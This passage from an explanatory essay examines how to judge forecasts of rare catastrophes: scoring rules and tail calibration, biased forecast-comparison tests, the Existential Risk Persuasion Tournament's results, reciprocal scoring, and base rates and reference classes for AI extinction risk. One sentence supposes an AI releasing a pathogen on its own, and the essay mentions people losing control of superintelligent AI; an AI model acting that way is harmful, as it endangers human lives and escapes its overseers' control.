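Lerch and colleagues also consider scores that keep every case but give more weight to accuracy at the extreme end. These restore the correct ranking of the three simulated forecasters, but they don't extract much more information from the data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two gave to the data, which the ordinary log score already does. Weighting can even do harm, because if the weight falls on a region that no outcome has reached, whoever gave that region the least probability always gets the best score.

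### Why no score can guarantee the tail

The *tail* of a forecast is the part that covers the most extreme outcomes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can guarantee that a forecast with a good score has the right tail. For any true distribution, as long as heavier tails are possible, there is a forecast with a badly wrong tail whose expected score is as close to the best possible as you like.

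Suppose yearly flood losses follow a bell curve. A forecaster uses the same bell curve but adds a one-in-a-million chance that the year's loss comes from a power law, under which enormous losses are much more common. Under the bell curve, a loss ten standard deviations above average has a probability of less than 10⁻²³. If its probability under the power law is 1 in 100, the forecaster's overall figure is about 10⁻⁸, more than a quadrillion times too high. This factor grows without limit for larger losses.

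This hardly affects the score. The forecast gives every outcome at least 0.999999 times its true probability, so it loses at most about a millionth of a point of log score per year. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it would take at least about three million years of data.

Brehmer and Strokorb's proof extends this to other proper rules:

1. Imagine that the forecaster's mixture were the truth. It would then have the best expected score, because the rule is proper.
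2. Anything the mixture loses to the pure bell curve in bell-curve years, it would therefore have to win back in power-law years.
3. Only one year in a million is a power-law year, so the loss in a bell-curve year can be at most about a millionth of what the mixture could gain in a power-law year.
4. Making the power-law share smaller shrinks the loss towards zero, but far enough out the tail is still wrong.

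One reply is that this limit comes from finite data rather than from scoring rules. If the mixture were the truth, a thousand years of records would include no power-law year 99.9% of the time, and then no method could tell the mixture from the bell curve. This seems right, but it means that the problem has no technical fix. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using many scoring rules together doesn't avoid the problem either. Brehmer and Strokorb add that people usually want to know something less extreme than the shape of the far tail, such as the loss exceeded in only one year in 100. Scores can assess forecasts of that.

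Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. Their *occurrence* check is whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as forecast, and their *severity* check is whether those that pass it exceed it by as much as forecast. A forecast is tail-calibrated if it passes both checks as the threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome. Both are necessary because a forecaster who makes every extreme loss ten times too likely can still be right about how large such losses are when they happen. Another might get the frequency right on average but fail to recognise the dangerous periods, and so underestimate the extreme losses when they happen. These checks can show what kind of mistake a forecaster is making, but they still need outcomes beyond the threshold.

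Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem applies when someone arrives at 1% by fitting a curve to smaller disasters and extending it to ones nobody has seen. Two curves can fit the smaller disasters almost equally well and give very different probabilities for the largest. The theorem does not apply to a direct dispute between 1% and 5%, because a forecast of a yes-or-no event is a single number with no tail. The expected scores of those two forecasts differ by a fixed amount that enough comparable questions would reveal.

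### Only the misses count

In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) explains why long records of extreme forecasts contain so little information. Suppose two forecasters each give a daily range that should contain the temperature 99% of the time. Under a standard scoring rule, each forecaster's daily penalty is the width of the range in degrees, plus 200 points for every degree by which the temperature falls outside it. The multiplier of 200 is 2 divided by the intended miss rate of 1%. The first forecaster's range is four degrees wide, and the second's extends one degree further at each end.

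Whenever the temperature falls inside both ranges, the first forecaster gains two points on the second, an amount known in advance. When it falls outside both, the second gains 198 points, which cancels the first's gains from 99 ordinary days. Which forecaster is better therefore depends on the misses, and Coelho calls their number the effective sample size. Ten thousand days of 99% ranges produce little more than 100 misses. A standard 250-day test of a bank's risk model, at the 97.5% level, produces about six.

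Coelho proves that no test can avoid this. Let H be the distance between the ends of the two forecasters' ranges and Δ the average difference in score. For some pairs of forecasts, any test with at most a 5% chance of error either way needs enough data for the expected number of misses to be at least about 1.6 × (H/Δ)². In seven real data sets, including electricity prices and road traffic, Δ was typically between a third and a half of H, which puts the minimum at roughly 6 to 13 misses. This minimum is the same however rare misses are, so testing 99.9% ranges takes ten times as many days as testing 99% ranges.

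Practical methods need more than this lower limit. Coelho tested one that remains valid no matter when the user stops. It typically needed between 191 and 237 misses to detect that a range was too narrow, whether the ranges were meant to contain 80% of outcomes or 99.5%. A cruder method, which takes into account only the largest possible difference in scores, needed at least 50 times as many days for the 99.5% ranges.

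The lower limit applies directly to yes-or-no questions, because Coelho's proof uses an outcome with two possible values. Separating the forecasters then means distinguishing two event rates, as with the banks. For rates of 1% and 5%, the inequality behind the proof gives a minimum of 65 questions, while a fixed test needs 181.

A long run of bank survivals is also evidence, so the phrase "only the misses count" can mislead. The strength of that evidence depends on how many failures the forecasts implied.

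### A test that rewards quiet periods

Economists often compare forecasts with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in scores by an estimate of its random variation. The difference is considered significant if this ratio is large enough. Coelho shows that when misses are scarce, the test favours the less cautious forecaster, regardless of which one is better.

If no outcome has fallen outside either range, the forecaster with the narrower range has gained a little every day. These gains are nearly constant, so the estimated variation is small and the ratio is very large. The result then looks like strong evidence when there is none. Coelho also proves that no test with properly controlled errors could favor the narrower forecast nearly as often, so the extra verdicts are mistakes rather than a sign of greater sensitivity.

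The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. After 30 banks survive, the 1% forecaster has beaten the 5% forecaster by the same amount 30 times. The estimated variation is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test would give the strongest possible result in favor of the 1% forecaster, but the Bayes factor is only about 3.4 to 1. If the true chance of failure were 5%, all 30 banks would still survive 21% of the time, and the test would then strongly favor the wrong forecaster.

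The bias persists after a few misses. In one simulation, Coelho compared two equally good forecasts of 99% ranges over 250 days. The test should have rated the narrower forecast better 2.5% of the time, but it did so 12.0% of the time with bell-curve outcomes and 18.6% with heavier tails. The rate was more than twice what it should have been in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses. Two standard corrections for small samples barely helped, but a version of the test that resamples the data to estimate how lopsided the score differences are removed most of the bias.

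Coelho then looked for the effect in the prices of seven stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225, from January 2000 to September 2026. Six standard models forecast the loss that an index should exceed on only 2.5% of days and the average loss on those days. Coelho ran the Diebold–Mariano test on every pair of models in separate windows of 250 days and checked each significant result against the remaining days.

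The ranking on the remaining days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one. The difference is uncertain because the windows share many of the same market crises, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. At the 99% level, where extreme losses are rarer, the figures were 21.1% and 10.5%, and the interval for the difference just touches zero. Most of the significant results agreed with the remaining days, so the test has some value, but it was wrong more often when it favoured the less cautious model, as the theory predicts.

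Coelho proves that market data can show that a less cautious forecast of the average loss on the worst days is worse, but can never show that it is better unless someone assumes a limit on how large losses can be. Without that limit, a huge loss with a chance too small to show up in the data could always reverse the ranking. Estimates of expected deaths from future disasters would have the same weakness if the death toll had no known limit, but the world's population sets one. Forecasts of the probability of a yes-or-no event do not have this weakness, because a single event can change the difference between two fixed forecasts' scores only by a fixed amount. A long enough record without events, on comparable and independent questions, can therefore show that the lower forecast is better.

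The catastrophe question offers no such record, because this century will happen only once. A century without a catastrophe is only 1.04 times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 5%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test with a 5% chance of selecting the 1% estimate when 5% is right can therefore have at most a 5.2% chance of selecting it when 1% is right.

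## What a tournament of experts and superforecasters showed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Researchers can't wait until 2100 to score forecasts of catastrophe, so the organisers asked people who disagreed to argue at length, to see whether anyone changed their mind, and scored the same people on questions that resolve within a few years.

### Four months of argument

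The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned the name in the intelligence community's tournaments or had come top in later ones run by the company Good Judgment. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. They were not a random sample of those fields. Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the organisers, explains that some were recruited through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about existential risk is common.

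The forecasting had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised them.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each merged team read a summary of another team's reasoning and made its final revisions.

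The tournament had 59 questions, many of them asked for several dates. Matt Clancy writes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. Because the questions about 2100 carried no such reward, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also paid participants for arguments that persuaded others and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

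A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The Black Death may not count under this definition, because its deaths occurred over decades. "Extinction" meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes together. The last row compares the superforecasters with the AI experts.

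| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates for AI differ by a factor of eight, more than the fivefold gap between 1% and 5%. Chance in who took part probably doesn't explain the difference. For extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the median was only about twice the bottom among superforecasters and three times among domain experts. These intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates each group's median, and that median can still be wrong.

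Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and a financial incentive to persuade.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Several participants blamed the format. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly by asking each person to cover at least 15 questions, and he noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met. Others complained that feedback in the written comment threads took more than a week to arrive and that their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, leaving roughly 40 experts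 and 70 superforecasters.

These complaints are plausible, but better conditions don't seem to have helped much. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and still hardly converged. In May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the organisers also contacted a few of the original participants, and most kept their estimates.

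Another explanation is that the two sides' disagreement wasn't about facts they could look up. The forecasters most concerned about AI and those least concerned gave surprisingly similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. In the estimates for 2100, forecasters who gave a high probability for an AI disaster also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI wouldn't produce that pattern, but a general belief about how fragile civilisation is would, and so would a habit of giving high or low numbers.

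The answers to the biological questions support the same conclusion. Experts thought engineered pathogens were much more dangerous than superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimate to the routes that make it up. Alternatively, the experts may have had some other route in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. Very few biological experts took part, and only seven completed the final survey.

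Part of the gap over AI came from different expectations about the technology. The organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate for AI-caused extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, which closes about a quarter of the distance to the experts' 3% in percentage points, or nearly half of it on the log-odds scale. McCluskey had independently guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become. These fractions are somewhat too high, because the experts' figure would presumably also rise if they assumed AGI. Much of the dispute was therefore about what happens after AGI arrives, and none of the near-term questions tested that.

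### The first 38 scores

In September 2025 the organisers published the first scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, counting every question that resolves separately. Those 38 covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

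Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The groups differed more on particular subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

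| AI result that occurred | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

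If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, and if they are counted as a single result, the factor is only between 2 and 4. Either way, the results are evidence that the experts had a better picture of AI progress, though both groups underestimated it.

Superforecasters came closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes and 600,000 tonnes respectively. Superforecasters had expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI. This made their forecasts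 more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI, so we can't tell from the scores whether the same caution is right for a technology that might cause an extinction.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The organisers say this is because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

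### What a correlation near zero leaves open

Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had put the risk from AI near 5% and the least accurate near 1%, for example, an outsider would have had a reason to prefer 5%.

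This rules out a strong relationship between *measured* accuracy and beliefs about risk. With 169 forecasters, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 in either direction, or 0.19 with only the 110 or so who stayed to the end. However, 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original superforecasting project, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistent accuracy from lucky guesses.

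As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the variation in people's scores on 100 questions reflects lasting skill and the other half is luck. On 38 questions, the share that reflects skill falls to about 28%. That much noise shrinks any correlation with skill to a little over half its true value, so a margin of 0.15 for measured accuracy becomes about 0.29 for skill.

A correlation of 0.29 between skill and estimates could be important. People's estimates of extinction risk differ so much that one standard deviation might be a factor of ten. If so, forecasters two standard deviations above average in skill could typically give estimates four times as high as average forecasters do, or a quarter as high, and the tournament could still have failed to detect the relationship. A factor of four is most of the difference between 1% and 5%.

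The calculation wrongly treats the questions as independent. Fast progress in language models raised the scores of everyone who expected it, on several questions at once, and a run of quiet years raised the scores of everyone who gives low probabilities to dramatic events. If the first group tends to worry about AI and the second does not, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero that does not reflect skill. The participants were also alike in ability, as the gap between their scores and the public's shows, which makes any correlation with ability hard to detect.

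The null result still does not favour either side. The organisers say that near-term accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates are most credible, and the data support little more than that. The 38 questions were also a weak test of small probabilities. Even if every question had been about a rare event and none of the events had occurred, the results would have favoured forecasts of 1% over forecasts of 5% by a likelihood ratio of less than 5 to 1.

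The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. If they brought the total to 100, the margin for skill would shrink only modestly, from 0.29 to about 0.21 on the same assumptions. They will be more useful for checking whether the participants who did best on forecasts two or three years ahead also did best on forecasts eight years ahead. If skill fades over eight years, there will be little reason to expect it in forecasts for 2100.

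Some questions separate the groups better than others. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, that will favour the experts by a Bayes factor of 9, and if he doesn't, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the result of that question will not help to choose between them.

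### Does ordinary forecasting skill carry over?

Those who trust the superforecasters' low estimates can point to how well calibrated superforecasters have been on elections, economic output, pandemics and the behaviour of simulated societies. This breadth suggests general habits of good judgment, not just knowledge of a few subjects. Subject expertise is a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews five kinds of evidence about who forecasts well and ranks them roughly by strength, with past accuracy first and expertise last.

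The selection effect that probably raised the estimates at the AI safety summit also applies to the tournament's experts, and the way they were recruited probably strengthened it. The superforecasters, by contrast, were not chosen for their views on catastrophe.

The opposing argument is that the superforecasters earned their record on the wrong kind of question, since those questions resolved within about two years and mostly had useful precedents. Astral Codex Ten notes that where there was plenty of past data, as with natural epidemics, experts and superforecasters both used it sensibly and gave broadly similar answers. They diverged over engineered pandemics, AI catastrophes and other things that had never happened. Williams calls it an open question whether the superforecasters' accuracy on short-run questions will carry over to long-run ones.

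The success of trend extrapolation makes this objection more serious. Someone who always expects the near future to resemble the recent past will do well on most questions and also give very low probabilities to unprecedented disasters. Because the same habit produces both, a good record doesn't show that the low estimate came from insight into the disaster. McCluskey reported that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. That was a reasonable lesson from 75 years of history, and it led them to give AI a 2.3% chance of a mathematical achievement that it reached within three years.

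Expecting continuity is usually right, and anyone who stopped doing so would be a terrible forecaster. But the tournament has no case in which some participants predicted a sharp break for good reasons and others predicted a different one for bad reasons. The AI questions come closest, and the experts did better on them, though foreseeing faster progress is different from foreseeing extinction.

Trusting the forecasters with the best records would not give a single answer. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9% on a very similar question. One reader of the organisers' announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with an excellent record, also gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. These groups may attract people already concerned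 about AI, so the comparison is weak, but it is some evidence against the idea that skilled forecasters in general think the risk is tiny.

Some forecasting skill seems likely to transfer, since the habits that help with elections are unlikely to be worthless elsewhere, but it is much harder to say how much weight this deserves. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started with a 33% chance of extinction from AI and lowered it to between 20% and 25% after reading the results. That change corresponds to a Bayes factor of between 1.5 and 2, which is small for the considered opinion of 169 people but hard to call unreasonable.

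### Paying people to predict each other

Ordinary tournaments reward accuracy once the outcome is known, and Karger and colleagues argued before this one began that such feedback comes too slowly for existential risk. The organisers instead used *reciprocal scoring*. Each forecaster is in one of two separate groups and earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the outcome. If everyone expects the other group to investigate carefully, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the true one.

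*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how this could go wrong. Three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because a forecaster who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if the other two know that one forecaster always does the serious modelling, only the 500 million answer is stable.

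That solution assumes that everyone who does the work expects other careful people to reach the same answer. This is false for the risk from AI, where careful people knew that their estimates still differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion.

The 2021 paper also gives a mathematical model in which forecasters care about two things, being close to the truth and being close to the other forecasters' average. Their best answer is a weighted average:

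forecast = (α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the strength of the prize. In the model, each person has one unbiased piece of information and no other reason to expect the others to differ, so both estimates in the formula are the same and everyone reports honestly. But suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and expects the other group to say 1%. With equal weights she should report 3%, and as the prize grows, her best answer approaches 1%, so the organisers would see agreement created by the payments.

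The main evidence for the method is an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. They forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered one group bonuses for accuracy under a Brier score, offered a second, the reciprocal group, bonuses for matching the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and told a third that winners would be drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-prize group. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable, and both clearly beat the third. The first two also spent similar amounts of time on the task. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group by a small but statistically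 significant margin.

So people can work just as hard to predict a skilled panel as to predict the world. However, the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes a few weeks later, so their answers were checked against reality. A panel forecasting extinction by 2100 has no such check. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 sets of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their answers converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations look sensible in hindsight. This is a weaker check than the one in the first study, because nobody can observe deaths under policies that governments did not adopt.

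*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, classifies reciprocal scoring as "output agreement in groups", meaning that people earn money for giving the same answer as others. The obvious objection is that this penalizes anyone who knows something the others don't. Karger and Monrad answer by using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for facts, which persuade people once somebody finds them, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose argument the other team has already read and rejected, which was the usual situation in the tournament.

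They also argue that forecasters have no reason to expect a panel with a strong track record to be biased. But this argument depends on the panel's skill carrying over to the question at hand, so reciprocal scoring can't establish that it does.

Participants predicted the others' answers separately from giving their own, which partly avoided the pressure to agree. Those who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, a pattern that did not appear for accuracy on the 38 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein rank measures that compare a forecaster with their peers second only to past accuracy as signs of skill, so this pattern is some support for the lower estimates. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, and by the end superforecasters outnumbered experts by nearly two to one. In a panel where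 low estimates are common, those who hold them will predict the panel better even if they have no special insight.

### Asking for 1% or for 1 in 100

All these comparisons take the stated numbers at face value. But Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, said in an interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Most of the evidence on how to ask for forecasts comes from events with a 20% to 80% chance of happening.

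The experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when answering in the form "1 in X" was part of a public survey that accompanied the tournament. According to Williams, the survey's respondents were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. Nobody knows how large the effect would be for the tournament's own participants. An employee of the organisers, speaking personally, expected it to be smaller, since most of the experts had already thought about their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

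Either the "1 in X" form or the rare examples that came with it could have lowered people's answers. One reader of the announcement thought the examples were the more likely cause and proposed giving some people rare examples written as percentages and others common examples written as "1 in X". Another expected the form to matter by itself, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections.

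Research on how people *read* probabilities gives the second view some support. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk less alarming as a percentage than as a frequency, so 5% seems smaller than 5 in every 100. Someone who feels that extinction is very unlikely and looks for a number to match that feeling would therefore choose a lower number when answering with a frequency. Readers also sometimes think 1 in 700 is likelier than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. But these effects are far too small to explain a millionfold difference.

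A useful experiment would be to ask experts and superforecasters for the chance of extinction from AI in both formats, without examples. If changing only the format changed a person's answer by more than a factor of five, some of the apparent disagreement between 1% and 5% could come from how people turn a feeling into a number.

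## What base rates and reference classes can add

People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely can point out that none has ever happened. Insurers and safety engineers routinely reason from uneventful records, and statisticians have two standard rules for turning such a record into a number.

### What a quiet record proves

The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not yet been observed. If each trial has a chance p of producing the event, the chance of n trials in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This falls to 5% when np reaches ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without the event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, a ferry company with 60 accident-free crossings can exclude accident rates above about 5% per crossing, but it needs about 300 to exclude rates above 1%.

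One estimate comes from the *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century while asking how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule starts by treating every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of n quiet trials is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m quiet trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that the next m trials will be quiet given that the last n were. The chance of at least one event in those m trials is therefore m/(n + m + 1), or 1/(n + 2) for a single trial. After 60 quiet crossings, the chance of an accident on the next one is 1 in 62.

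Suppose that, at the end of 2026, one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 5%. If both spread the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2027, their yearly risks are about 1 in 7,400 and 1 in 1,400. A 2027 without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by a Bayes factor of 1.0006. At that rate, it would take about 5,400 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

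The yearly risk probably isn't constant, because it depends on what AI systems can do. Suppose it doubles every ten years and still adds up to 1% or 5% by 2100. Less than a two-thousandth of the total then falls in 2027, so a quiet 2027 favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.00002. Ten quiet years from 2027 to 2036 would provide less than half as much evidence as a single quiet year at constant risk. The 70 or so quiet years since AI research began are also weak evidence, because for most of that time no AI system could have caused a catastrophe, so both sides would have expected nothing to happen.

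Years without a catastrophe matter more when someone expects the danger to come early. Suppose the person at 5% assigns four of those five percentage points to the years before 2031. If no catastrophe happens by then, her estimate for the rest of the century should fall to about 1%, close to what her opponent believes. The Bayes factor for those four years is only about 1.04, so they are weak evidence that she had been wrong. The two would then agree because the period they disagreed about had passed. This only works if she keeps to her original dates, and people whose forecasts fail often move the date instead.

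### One case, many classes

Both rules need a list of comparable trials, so someone has to decide what counts as comparable. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. He imagined an insurer who wants to know whether a certain John Smith will live another year. The one-year survival rate is 98 in 100 for men aged 30, perhaps 90 in 100 for residents of India, and 20 in 100 for men with cancer. John Smith belongs to all three groups, and all three rates can be accurate.

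When one class lies inside another, Venn advised using the narrower one, as long as it contains enough cases for a stable average. But classes can also overlap without either containing the other. He supposed that nine out of ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An English person with tuberculosis belongs to both classes. Both statistics could be true whether nearly all such people died there or nearly all recovered. Venn pointed out that although we might guess that the state of someone's lungs matters more than their birthplace, we would be relying on medical knowledge that isn't in the statistics.

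Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works for life insurance. For AI, the narrowest class that covers everything people worry about, "systems more capable than humans at nearly everything", has no past members. Every class with reliable statistics leaves out some feature that one side considers decisive.

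Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises whether probability is defined as a frequency or as a degree of belief. If degrees of belief only have to be consistent with each other, 1% and 5% are equally acceptable and nothing in the world counts against either. If they also have to fit the evidence, the believer must decide which past cases are evidence for this one, and the problem returns. Hájek's solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. John Smith has one chance of surviving the year given that he is 30 and another given that he has cancer, but no chance apart from any such condition. This removes the contradiction, but an insurer must still decide which chance to use in setting his premium.

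The choice of reference class makes an enormous difference for AI. We can apply Laplace's rule to three records, none of which includes a human extinction: about 70 years of AI research, about 200,000 years of our species, and about ten transformative technologies, if we count generously from agriculture and writing to nuclear power and the internet.

| Reference class | Quiet trials | Laplace's estimate for the period to 2100 | 95% upper limit |
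|---|---|---|---|
| Years of AI research | 70 | 51% | 96% |
| Transformative technologies | 10 | 8% | 26% |
| Years of human existence | 200,000 | 0.04% | 0.1% |

The estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 1,400, although the arithmetic is the same and every record is accurate. None of the three reference classes can settle a dispute between estimates of 1% and 5%. The records for the two AI-related classes are too short to exclude either figure. The record of human existence seems to exclude both, but only if a year with advanced AI is as safe as a typical year in that record.

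The 51% also depends on Laplace's starting assumption. Before any data, his rule gives a 50% chance of extinction in the first year of AI research, which nobody would have believed in 1956. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed another common starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. It lowers the three estimates to about 30%, 4.5% and 0.02%. The estimate for the technologies was 8% under Laplace's assumption, and ten cases are too few to show much about where between 4.5% and 8% the truth lies.

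The list of technologies is also easy to change. With 30 technologies instead of 10, Laplace's estimate falls to 3%. If we count only technologies that could plausibly have ended humanity, and find two, it rises to 25%.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class is similar enough to AI to support a probability estimate. They accept that choosing a class always involves judgement, but say its usefulness depends on how closely the process behind the past events resembles the process behind the one being forecast. In car insurance, changing the data set might move the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a class for political events is harder. They quote Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, on whether Greece would leave the euro.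 No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

In their view, extinction from AI is far more unusual than anything on Tetlock's list. They consider three reference classes that others have proposed: animal extinctions, past economic transformations and accidents that caused mass deaths. They argue that none of these is relevant to whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. They allow that the past can offer qualitative lessons, but not a percentage that would justify a costly policy to people who doubt it.

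The classes fail in different ways, so they are worth taking separately.

One possible reference class is species displaced by more capable ones. At least four other human species lived at the same time as ours, and all are now extinct. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) says that our lineage probably drove some hominin species to extinction. If all four count as displacements, Laplace's rule gives a rate of 83%. But climate and disease may have contributed to those losses, and the rate becomes small if the class includes other mammals, since most of those that live alongside people have survived so far. More importantly, the competition was between organisms that evolved to survive and reproduce, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems will compete with people in anything like this way.

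The reference class of past technologies has the opposite bias. Most of them could not have killed everyone, so their safe record is little evidence about the safety of a technology that could. The relevant members are few and recent. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

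Accidents and attacks provide plenty of cases, but these are far smaller than the catastrophes in dispute. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* illustrates the problem with a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls closely follow a power law. Extending that power law to the entire human population gives terrorists about a three-in-a-billion chance of wiping out humanity within 50 years.

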